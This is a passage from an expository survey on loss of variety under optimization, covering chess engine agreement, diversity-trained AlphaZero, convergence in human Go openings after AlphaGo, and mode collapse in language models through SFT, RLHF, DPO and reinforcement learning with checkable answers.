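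The 80% limit depends on how many moves tie for best. Uri Blass, a third participant, thought many positions have more than two moves that preserve the theoretical result. A perfect player choosing among them at random might then match Stockfish or Leela less than half the time. If every position had five such moves, two perfect players choosing this way would agree only 20% of the time, less often than the engines in the test did.

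Blass added that choosing randomly among these moves would be a poor strategy, because it could let even a weak opponent draw. Engines pick the move with the highest estimated value, which breaks most of the ties. They may therefore agree more than perfect players would, because their objective is in effect narrower.

### Other reasons engines might agree

The late Leela networks may also have agreed because they were built and trained in the same way. Laskos noted that they might have learned to choose the same move even if it wasn't the best one. The software alone can't explain the agreement, because the early network ran in the same version of the Leela program and agreed with the late networks much less.

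The short thinking times are another concern, because in a tenth of a second Leela mostly plays the move its network ranks first before any search. Tripling the time raised the agreement between most of the networks by one or two points, but three tenths of a second is still very little time.

The 40% of positions with a clear best move account for only part of the agreement. Even if the late networks had agreed on all of them, they would have needed to agree on 52% to 58% of the other positions to reach 71% to 75% overall. We can't tell how much of that agreement comes from better judgement and how much from shared preferences between nearly equal moves.

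*Comparing move choices of chess search engines* (Levene and Bar-Ilan, 2005) found that two leading earlier engines, Fritz 8 and Junior 9, still differed substantially in their choice of moves when given much more time, up to 30 minutes per position.

Engines can also agree because one programmer has borrowed from another. In 2019, the chess programmer Ed Schröder published a comparison of 135 engines on his site, rebel13.nl. He and Chris Whittington limited each engine to looking one move ahead, so that its choice depended mostly on how it scored positions. Apparently unrelated engines agreed about 30% to 40% of the time. Versions of Stockfish released a year apart agreed 74% of the time, but as the engine improved, this fell to 50% after five years and 39% after nine, which is within the range for apparently unrelated engines.

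Several engines became more like Stockfish just as they became much stronger. Shredder's agreement with Stockfish rose from 45% to 65% between versions 12 and 13, while its rating rose by more than 300 points. Schröder and Whittington suspected that Shredder had borrowed Stockfish's way of scoring positions. In their *Similarity Report 2019 Addendum*, they repeated the test on 160,000 positions and found that Shredder 13 was most like Stockfish 6 or 7, not the stronger Stockfish 10, which fits borrowing better than convergence on the best moves.

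Since 2020, Stockfish and many other engines have used small neural networks to score positions. Rebel13.nl's *NNUE Research Project* (2021) reported that tests based on matching moves don't work for these networks, and compared the scores they gave instead. Again, engines with related networks were the most alike. So the figures from 2019 may not describe the engines of 2026, and repeating Laskos's test with newer engines and longer thinking times would be useful.

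### Training AlphaZero to play in different ways

If strong engines tend to agree, they may also share blind spots. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, trained a team of ten AlphaZero players to play well but differently, much as quality-diversity methods do. All ten share one neural network, and an extra input selects which player it acts as. Nine of them receive a reward that combines winning with being different:

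r = λ × (reward for winning) + (1 − λ) × (reward for difference)

The tenth, called player 0, is rewarded only for winning. The reward for difference works as follows:

1. For each player, average where its pieces stand over many games.
2. Find the teammate whose average is most similar, and call the distance between them d.
3. Reward the player for positions that make it less like that teammate, multiplying the reward by 1 − (d/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ₀ is a target distance.

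The multiplier falls to zero when d reaches the target, so the player is then rewarded only for winning. Beyond the target it becomes negative and makes the two players more alike again. Without this limit, players often end up strong or different, but not both.

Zahavy and colleagues tested the team on puzzles that confuse engines. Some are fortresses, where one side has far more pieces but can't break through. An ordinary AlphaZero with a smaller training budget solved only 12% of one set and 4% of another. When it practised by playing itself from the puzzle positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 76% of the first set and 96% of the second. The same learning method could therefore find most of the solutions, but normal training games rarely led to positions where it would learn them.

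The team was not trained on the puzzles. With the full training budget, it solved about 9% more puzzles than player 0 on a set of 200 that chess enthusiasts had collected. On four other sets, it ranged from slightly worse than player 0 to less than 2% better. These figures use a rule that picks one player's answer without access to the solution. The team did much better when a puzzle counted as solved if any player solved it, so often at least one player found the right answer but the rule didn't pick it.

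On a set of puzzles from the website Lichess, several different players together solved more than player 0 did in the same number of tries, so the benefit didn't come only from having more tries.

Player 0 alone was 30 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero in games between them, and choosing the most suitable player for each opening raised the lead to 50 points. Player 0 was the best overall but wasn't the best in any single opening. Each choice relied on the results of hundreds of other games from the same opening, so the gain depends on being able to prepare. The 74 openings also heavily favoured one side, and the players had only about a tenth of a second per move.

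Zahavy and colleagues then counted how many different moves the team chose in each of 3,233 opening positions.

| Positions the search examines per move | Average number of different moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 2.45 |
| 100,000 | 1.65 |

As the players searched more, they kept getting stronger, but their variety rose and then fell. Zahavy and colleagues suggest this may be an example of the "spinning top" hypothesis, which holds that players of a game vary most at middling skill. They cite a finding that human chess is most diverse at a rating of about 1600. But the players were also trained with 400 positions per move, so the differences between them may have been tuned to that amount of search.

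### What engines did to human play

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Professional players soon began studying with similar programs. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The study used a strong Go program to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. It measured novelty by how soon each game departed from every previous game in the records.

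The quality and novelty of moves both rose sharply after AlphaGo. Adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, novel moves had a winning chance about 0.61 percentage points lower than familiar ones before AlphaGo, and about 0.09 points lower afterwards.

Players did more than memorize the program's moves. About 40% of their moves matched the program's, but the other 60% improved too, as did play after move 20, when nearly every game has reached a new position. But the study compares play before and after AlphaGo, so it can't establish that novelty caused the improvement.

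New moves can still make players more alike if everyone adopts the same ones. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the first eight moves played in a corner of the Go board, where professionals often follow standard patterns. The four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total before strong Go programs became public in 2017, and up to 37% afterwards. The chance that two randomly chosen patterns would match rose from about 0.5% to 5%, as if the number of equally common patterns had fallen from 200 to 20.

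The most popular new pattern had almost never occurred before 2017, which explains how both studies can be right. Shin and colleagues compared players with earlier play, while Choi and colleagues compared them with one another.

The best players also converged the most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 67% of the patterns used by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that top players better understand the programs' recommendations, which come without explanations.

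AI looks less important over a longer history of Go. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, calculated the effective number of openings in 118,000 games between people from 1600 to 2024. That number was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. AI then moderately increased variety and caused a brief burst of change. Beheim counted only the first two moves of each game, so players could have converged on later moves without affecting this measure.

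Beheim found that the earlier decline in variety happened as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) therefore warns against blaming AI for convergence without considering how players share information. The internet, for example, helps a good opening spread whether a person or a program discovered it.

Similarly, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that the variety of openings across an online chess platform falls as its users gain experience with AI analysis. In a survey of chess experts for *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 70% agreed that style would lose its meaning if chess were solved, but all of them thought surprise and variability would still matter in games between people.

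Engines may also have changed how people play after the opening. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. In professional Go games from 1980 to 2026, this interdependence began to rise after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its earlier level. Professionals now leave more fights unresolved, as engines do, but they still make more mistakes as those fights accumulate.

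Much of the variety in Go may therefore have moved to later in the game. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on standard corner patterns and more on the later stages, where games diverge and preparation with a program helps less.

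## Loss of variety when language models are trained on human preferences, from 2022

AlphaZero's only training objective was to win. Developers train language models on several objectives in turn, and the models' answers usually become less varied during this training.

### From base model to RLHF

Developers begin by training a base model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It scores best when its probabilities match the ways people really continue a passage. If writers finish a sentence in twenty ways, a good base model gives some probability to all twenty. Turning it into an assistant takes three more stages:

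1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to predict good answers to example prompts.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer they will prefer. The reward model can then give any answer a score.
3. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its state after SFT.

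The last two stages, which make up RLHF, change the goal from predicting text to earning reward. A base model predicts text badly if it always continues a passage in the same way, but without the penalty, a model would earn the highest possible reward by always giving the answer that the reward model scores highest.

### The claim that RLHF causes mode collapse

The idea that RLHF makes models repetitive spread through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus. It compared two OpenAI models, the older base model davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci-002. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on the next token. When janus asked for a random whole number from 0 to 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly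 with a slight preference for 42.

Even when janus changed a few words partway through the answer about bugs, the model often adapted the next sentence or two and then returned to the same ending. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense. So the model did not simply behave like a base model sampled at a lower temperature.

janus blamed RLHF, but later added a correction: text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated answers. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model didn't settle on 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's choices were not consistently more spread out than those of the other two, and the clearest collapse was in the supervised model.

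A commenter objected that the follow-up had measured the wrong thing, the entropy of the next token. A model can vary its wording and still end every story with a wedding party, as one early RLHF model did. The commenter compared this to a chess game in which many different moves lead to the same result. The commenter had also found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive than text-davinci-002 at writing poems. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later reported that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on variety in single tokens and in whole answers.

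### A controlled comparison

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the stages under controlled conditions. They trained LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. SFT used about 120,000 posts with summaries, and the reward model was trained on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries. They also tested best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one.

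To measure variety, they took 500 posts and had each model summarize every post 16 times. They used three measures:

- **Wording:** how many different short sequences of words appear, adjusted for length.
- **Meaning:** how far apart the summaries are when another model converts each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning.
- **Logic:** how often sentences from different summaries contradict rather than imply one another.

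The RLHF model summarized Reddit posts better than the SFT model did, and also news articles, which it had not trained on. When it summarized the same post repeatedly, its summaries varied much less in wording and meaning, though not in logic. Its summaries of different posts also varied slightly less. Using a reward model to choose the best of 16 summaries did not reduce variety across posts in wording or meaning, so this kind of selection can't by itself explain the loss across posts.

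Kirk and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and generalization, meaning performance on unfamiliar inputs. However, their evidence on variety and their evidence on generalization come mostly from different tasks. In summarizing, quality fell by about as much for all three methods when the inputs changed from Reddit posts to news articles. RLHF generalized clearly better on a test of instructions with several steps, but the team's first checks of instruction-following models found no meaningful difference in variety. The team suspected that its measures worked poorly on long answers.

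### Why maximizing reward can reduce variety

Even perfect training can produce a narrow model, because the objective has a narrow optimum. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and π_ref the model before reinforcement learning. Training tries to maximize

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))]. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. It plays the opposite role to the β in Ortega and Braun's rule, since optimization pressure is now 1/β.

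The best distribution follows in three steps:

1. Define π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.
3. Substitute this into the objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, leaving J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π = π*. The optimum is therefore

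π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This is Ortega and Braun's rule again, with the starting model as the agent's habits.

Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B, to which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Because their rewards are equal, training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio stays at 9 to 1 at every β. The effective number of answers is 1.4 both before and after training.

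Now suppose B scores 0.1 higher than A.

| β | Share of answers that are B | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 11% | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 1.7 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 2.0 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 1.0 |

As with the agent with bad habits, variety rises while the reward cancels the initial preference, then falls. If the bonus went to A instead, variety would only fall, and A's share would already be 98.5% at a β of 0.05.

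GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings make collapse the correct solution to the training problem. At a β of 0.001, which they say is common, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that start out equally likely makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. Such a small gap may not reflect a real difference in quality. Kirk's reward model agreed with people's choices on only 76% of pairs of Reddit summaries, so it is unlikely to have ranked near-equal answers reliably.

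They tested the case of equal rewards by training a small language model to output a random 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended up giving a single answer. Most chose 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula doesn't explain the runs that chose 2, because it never reverses a preference between answers with equal rewards. Those runs were probably more like the evolving populations in which one of several equally good types took over by chance.

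*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a rare success counts for more.

### Changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different correction, called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). In each batch of answers, it works as follows:

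1. Set a threshold for a good answer.
2. Among the good answers, find the one that the starting model thought most likely. Call it z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β ln(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).
4. Leave the rewards of the other answers alone, and train as usual.

In the example with equal rewards, A is z and keeps its reward, while B's reward rises by β ln 9, or about 0.11 when β is 0.05. The exponential turns this bonus into a factor of 9, which exactly cancels B's disadvantage, so the optimum gives each answer half the probability.

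With MARA, many runs of the 1-or-2 task produced the two numbers about equally often without more mistakes. The gains on creative questions were less clear. The starting model gave 4.0 distinct kinds of answer on average, two ordinary methods gave 3.9 and 4.0, and two versions of MARA gave 4.1 and 4.6, with standard errors of about 0.25. MARA's answers also scored higher with a separate reward model, but on the measure of meaning they were no more varied than those from ordinary training. In a drug-design task, MARA found slightly more high-scoring molecules. MARA can only promote good answers that appear in a batch, so it doesn't help with those the model almost never produces.

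Theory and experiment also disagree about the penalty. A higher β should bring the optimum closer to the starting model and so restore variety. But Kirk and colleagues raised β and got worse, less varied summaries, which they did not explain. Training may have stopped before it reached the optimum, and the formula describes only the optimum.

### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Many companies release only a finished model, which makes it hard to tell which stage reduced variety. Olmo 3 is an exception, because its developers published the model after every stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters. All descend from one base model through three lines of training:

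- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked examples of reasoning by two other AI models.
- **Instruct** started from Think after its SFT stage, then learned from about 2.2 million examples with a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning.

After SFT, Think and Instruct both went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Both then went through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Karouzos's team generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

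| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety before any preference training of its own. DPO then had little variety left to remove, because the preferred and rejected answers were already much alike. Instruct regained some of the variety that Think had lost in SFT, then lost much of it in DPO. The recovery suggests that the range of sources matters, but Instruct differed from Think in both its starting point and its examples, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. SFT also isn't entirely separate from preference training, because examples written by RLHF models such as GPT-4 may pass on those models' lack of variety.

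The base model gave about 3.4 distinct answers in 16, and the finished Think and Instruct models gave about 1.8, by a measure that discounts similar answers. On story prompts the number fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Think's stories became more varied in wording (from 0.23 to 0.80) but less varied in meaning (from 0.54 to 0.20). This supports the commenter who thought that token entropy could miss repetitive stories.

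Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison on six tasks using only correct answers. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got about half its attempts right, while Think got 93% right. The narrowing was harmful where a model's most common answer was wrong. On questions designed to catch common misconceptions, taking the majority answer from 16 attempts was less accurate than taking a single answer for every model.

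RL-Zero kept most of the base model's variety, but its versions got only 50% to 61% of the school problems right. It is therefore not evidence that a model can keep nearly all its variety and still match the accuracy of the other two lines.

SFT matters in larger models too. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) tracked the similarity between answers across the training stages of models as large as Olmo 3 32B and Tulu 70B. Similarity rose through the stages but was already established during SFT. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT has no built-in bias towards collapse. Depending on the model and the examples, it can leave answers less or more varied than the examples the model should imitate.

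The variety left after training also differs between companies' models. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) took ten answers to each of 200 questions and grouped the similar ones. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.3 groups per question, and its instruction-following version averaged 3.6. Instruction-following models from Meta and Mistral averaged 7.3 and 7.9. The Meta and Mistral models are smaller and have different base models, so the comparison doesn't show how much variety each one lost.

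### Preferences for typical answers

The formula for π* preserves the balance between equally good answers only if they receive equal rewards, and human raters may not reward them equally. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people systematically prefer familiar text, as research in cognitive psychology would suggest, and reports finding this typicality bias in preference data. Even when two answers are equally correct, raters tend to favour the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability.

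A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose the reward for each answer includes a bonus of α ln π_ref(y), so that likelier answers score higher. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is now the reward for real quality. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the 9-to-1 ratio between A and B becomes 81 to 1. The effective number of answers falls from 1.4 to 1.07. More data wouldn't help, because a reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly would also learn the bias.

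If training amplifies what the starting model already favours, the result should be predictable from the base model. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) found that, for random numbers, the base model's early preference predicted which number the trained model would settle on. A preference found in one family's base model could even predict the result in another family. janus had seen little relation between the preferences of davinci and text-davinci-002, but davinci was the wrong comparison because, as commenters on the follow-up pointed out, OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 from a different model, code-davinci-002.

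### Getting the variety back with a prompt

A model that always tells the same joke may still be able to produce others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which doesn't change the model's weights. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random using those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. Repeating a joke within a set would be a mistake, but a model asked for one joke at a time can give the same typical joke every time.

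Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many possible answers. A single reply covered about 6% of those answers. When asked to list up to 100, Llama 8B covered 92% and GPT-4o covered 93%. Also asking for probabilities changed these figures to 94% and 87%. The models could therefore still produce nearly all the answers. This is harder to establish for stories, because nobody has a complete list of the good ideas a model might have lost.

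janus had noticed something similar in 2022. text-davinci-002 gave a fairly even spread of numbers when the prompt looked like a session with the Python programming language, where a random-number function would supply the answer. The model had also described the shapes of letters in much the same way whichever letter it was asked about, but a few varied examples in the prompt led to reasonably accurate descriptions.

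Other changes help less. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks but barely changed variety. They conclude that developers can't fix the loss only by changing how the models are used after training. Their test doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because they didn't try asking for several answers at once.

A model can also give many different answers without reproducing the differences between people. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) had ten open models imitate groups of people on two tasks. In one, people had chosen which of 88 colours they most associated with a word, such as "chalk". Each person answered twice, which let the researchers separate one person's inconsistency from differences between people. In the other, people judged which of two things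 was more similar to a third, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch.

The researchers simulated different people by raising the temperature, describing imaginary individuals in the prompt, or adding unrelated text. Unrelated text increased variety the most. A few models without preference training matched people on some similarity judgements, but no model showed humanlike variety overall. Preference-trained models usually had the same variety as their counterparts or less, though some Gemma models had more when the researchers changed the temperature. Averaging many answers from one model may therefore give a reasonable picture of a typical person but miss how people disagree.

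### Does greater capability cause the loss?

Comparing a base model with an RLHF model doesn't isolate capability, because the base model is trained to reproduce the variety of human text and the RLHF model is trained to write answers that people prefer. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that a base model's answers were 3.15 times as diverse as those of its preference-trained version, whose answers scored 5.95 times as high for quality. The preference-trained version is more capable at the assistant's task, but its training also concentrates its choices, and either difference could affect variety.

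The prompting results make a general loss of options less likely, at least for simple questions, because the models could still reach other answers even though they chose from a narrower set. For harder tasks, similarity between chosen answers doesn't show whether the model has lost the alternatives or just stopped choosing them. A better test is how many different problems a model can solve given many attempts, which researchers have used to study training on checkable answers.

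Models of different sizes from one family offer a cleaner comparison. Kirk and colleagues trained five sizes of Meta's OPT model to summarize Reddit posts. Larger models generally wrote better summaries. The table shows how much repeated summaries of the same post varied in meaning.

| Parameters | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 350 million | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.15 |
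| 2.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The type of training affected variety far more than model size did. After SFT, variety fell slightly as models got larger. After RLHF, it showed no steady trend with size until the largest model, where it halved. That drop could be due to the training settings, since the team had too little computing power to try many different settings on its largest models.

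Among more recent models, larger ones often give less varied answers. *NoveltyBench* (2025) found that Claude 3 and GPT-4o models averaged fewer than three distinct answers in ten tries, while the small Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B were the most varied. The larger models gave better single answers, but their advantage shrank as users wanted a larger number of different answers. Companies also trained these models differently, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* reports that within model families, too, quality rises and uniqueness falls as models grow.

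Counting only good answers can reverse the result. Shypula and colleagues found that, after accounting for quality, larger models within a family produced more variety than smaller ones, although the smaller models produced more for their size. A small model can look varied because it fails in many ways, and a larger one can avoid those failures while giving good answers that the small one rarely gives.

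## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, 2025 and 2026

Training on problems with checkable answers is a cleaner test than preference training of how capability affects variety, because the task stays the same and the model clearly gets better at it.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs tests. One common algorithm, GRPO, works as follows:

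1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The program scores them.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. RLVR can therefore directly reinforce only solutions the model already sometimes finds, which is the main reason to doubt that it adds new ones.

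### Pass@k

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Putting p = 0.2 into the first formula gives 67%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is the true value.

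Two hypothetical models attempt ten problems. Model A solves each problem with probability 0.1. Model B solves six of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

Model B is much better with a few attempts, and model A is better with nine or more. Which model has more reachable solutions depends on how many attempts count as realistic.

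### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing between base models and their RLVR-trained versions. They tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models scored higher with few attempts, but the base models usually overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

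They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

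The gain at one attempt is much larger than the loss at 256 attempts, but after step 150 the model gained only 3 points on new problems at one attempt and lost more than 4 at 256. The loss also depends on the algorithm. Of six algorithms compared, three beat the base model's pass@256 on the new problems, by 0.1 to 0.6 points.

On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

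Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably without adding new ones. They also report that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. Lower randomness doesn't fully explain the narrowing, because the trained model still fell behind the base model when they raised its temperature until the two models' entropy matched. A model trained instead to imitate a stronger model's worked answers stayed ahead of the base model at every k they tested.

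### How practice on one problem can hurt another

Rewarding correct answers can make some problems harder for a model to solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) explains this by assuming that a model applies the same strategies to many problems. Suppose strategy X solves six problems out of ten and strategy Y solves the other four. A base model that uses X 60% of the time and Y otherwise solves 52% of the problems in one attempt and over 99% within ten. Training favours X because it works more often. If the model ends up using X 99% of the time, it solves 60% in one attempt but only 64% within ten.

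Liu proves that when each strategy is the only one that solves some of the problems, any change that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. If the success rate falls on the hardest problems, the base model's pass@k must exceed the trained model's at some k. Neither result holds in every case. A strategy that does nearly as well as these specialized strategies on every problem can replace them without lowering the success rate on any problem. And if the model had a separate policy for each problem, ideal training would never lower the success rate on any of them.

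Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of solvable problems. But the proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't rule out training that produces a new strategy. The theorem about optimization pressure similarly assumes a fixed set of options.

Training can also bring a solution within practical reach without teaching the model any new step. Suppose a solution needs ten steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would find the solution about once in ten billion tries. If practice on easier problems raised the rate for each step to 90%, the model would succeed about 35% of the time.

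### Longer and broader training

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that their training was too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning finds strategies that base models can't reach even with extensive sampling. The two results may be compatible, because the table above stops at 450 steps and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result.

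NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from ProRL, which trains models for longer, shrank after thousands of steps, and performance sometimes began to fall. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, has the model write more answers to each problem during training, which makes rare solutions more likely to earn a reward. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 8 answers contains a correct one only about 8% of the time, while a group of 500 almost always does.

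Yue and colleagues tried a small version of this, with groups of 32 answers instead of 8. Pass@k improved slightly at large k, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They had the resources for only 220 steps, so this is weak evidence against broader training.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do, in this case with a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones. That would fit the ten-step example, where success on easy problems makes the hard one reachable.

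### When entropy runs out

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families on mathematics and code, and measured the average entropy of the model's choice of next token. Over 2,400 training steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200.

Performance R on test problems closely followed

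R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of problems. Since exp(H) is the effective number of next tokens, each equal cut in that number goes with an equal gain in performance. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. The model scores 0.40 when its effective number of next tokens is 1.5, and 0.45 when it is 1.25. When entropy runs out, H is 0, the effective number is 1 and the score reaches its ceiling of b − a, which is 0.50.

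The relation, fitted to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, predicted their scores over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms also produced the same curve for one model.

For one idealized form of training, the change in entropy at each step is approximately

−η Cov(ln π, A)

where η is the step size, π is the probability of a choice and A is its advantage. Entropy falls when the choices that earn rewards are already the likely ones, as they usually are in these models. Rewarding a rare correct choice raises entropy, just as pressure at first made the agent with bad habits less predictable.

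A tiny share of tokens causes most of the fall. At the start of one run, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Cui and colleagues therefore limited the effect of training on the tokens with the highest covariance. With the better of their two methods, a 32-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 45.8 to 52.2, and a 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 38.6 to 40.6.

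The predicted ceiling therefore applies to a particular training method, and the model can exceed it with a different one. Cui and colleagues also say the relation may not be universal, since other teams have seen different patterns. Liu derives a curve of the same form for a model with many strategies whose success rates are spread evenly just below the best. The derivation holds only for a middle range of entropy, which excludes the point where entropy reaches zero.

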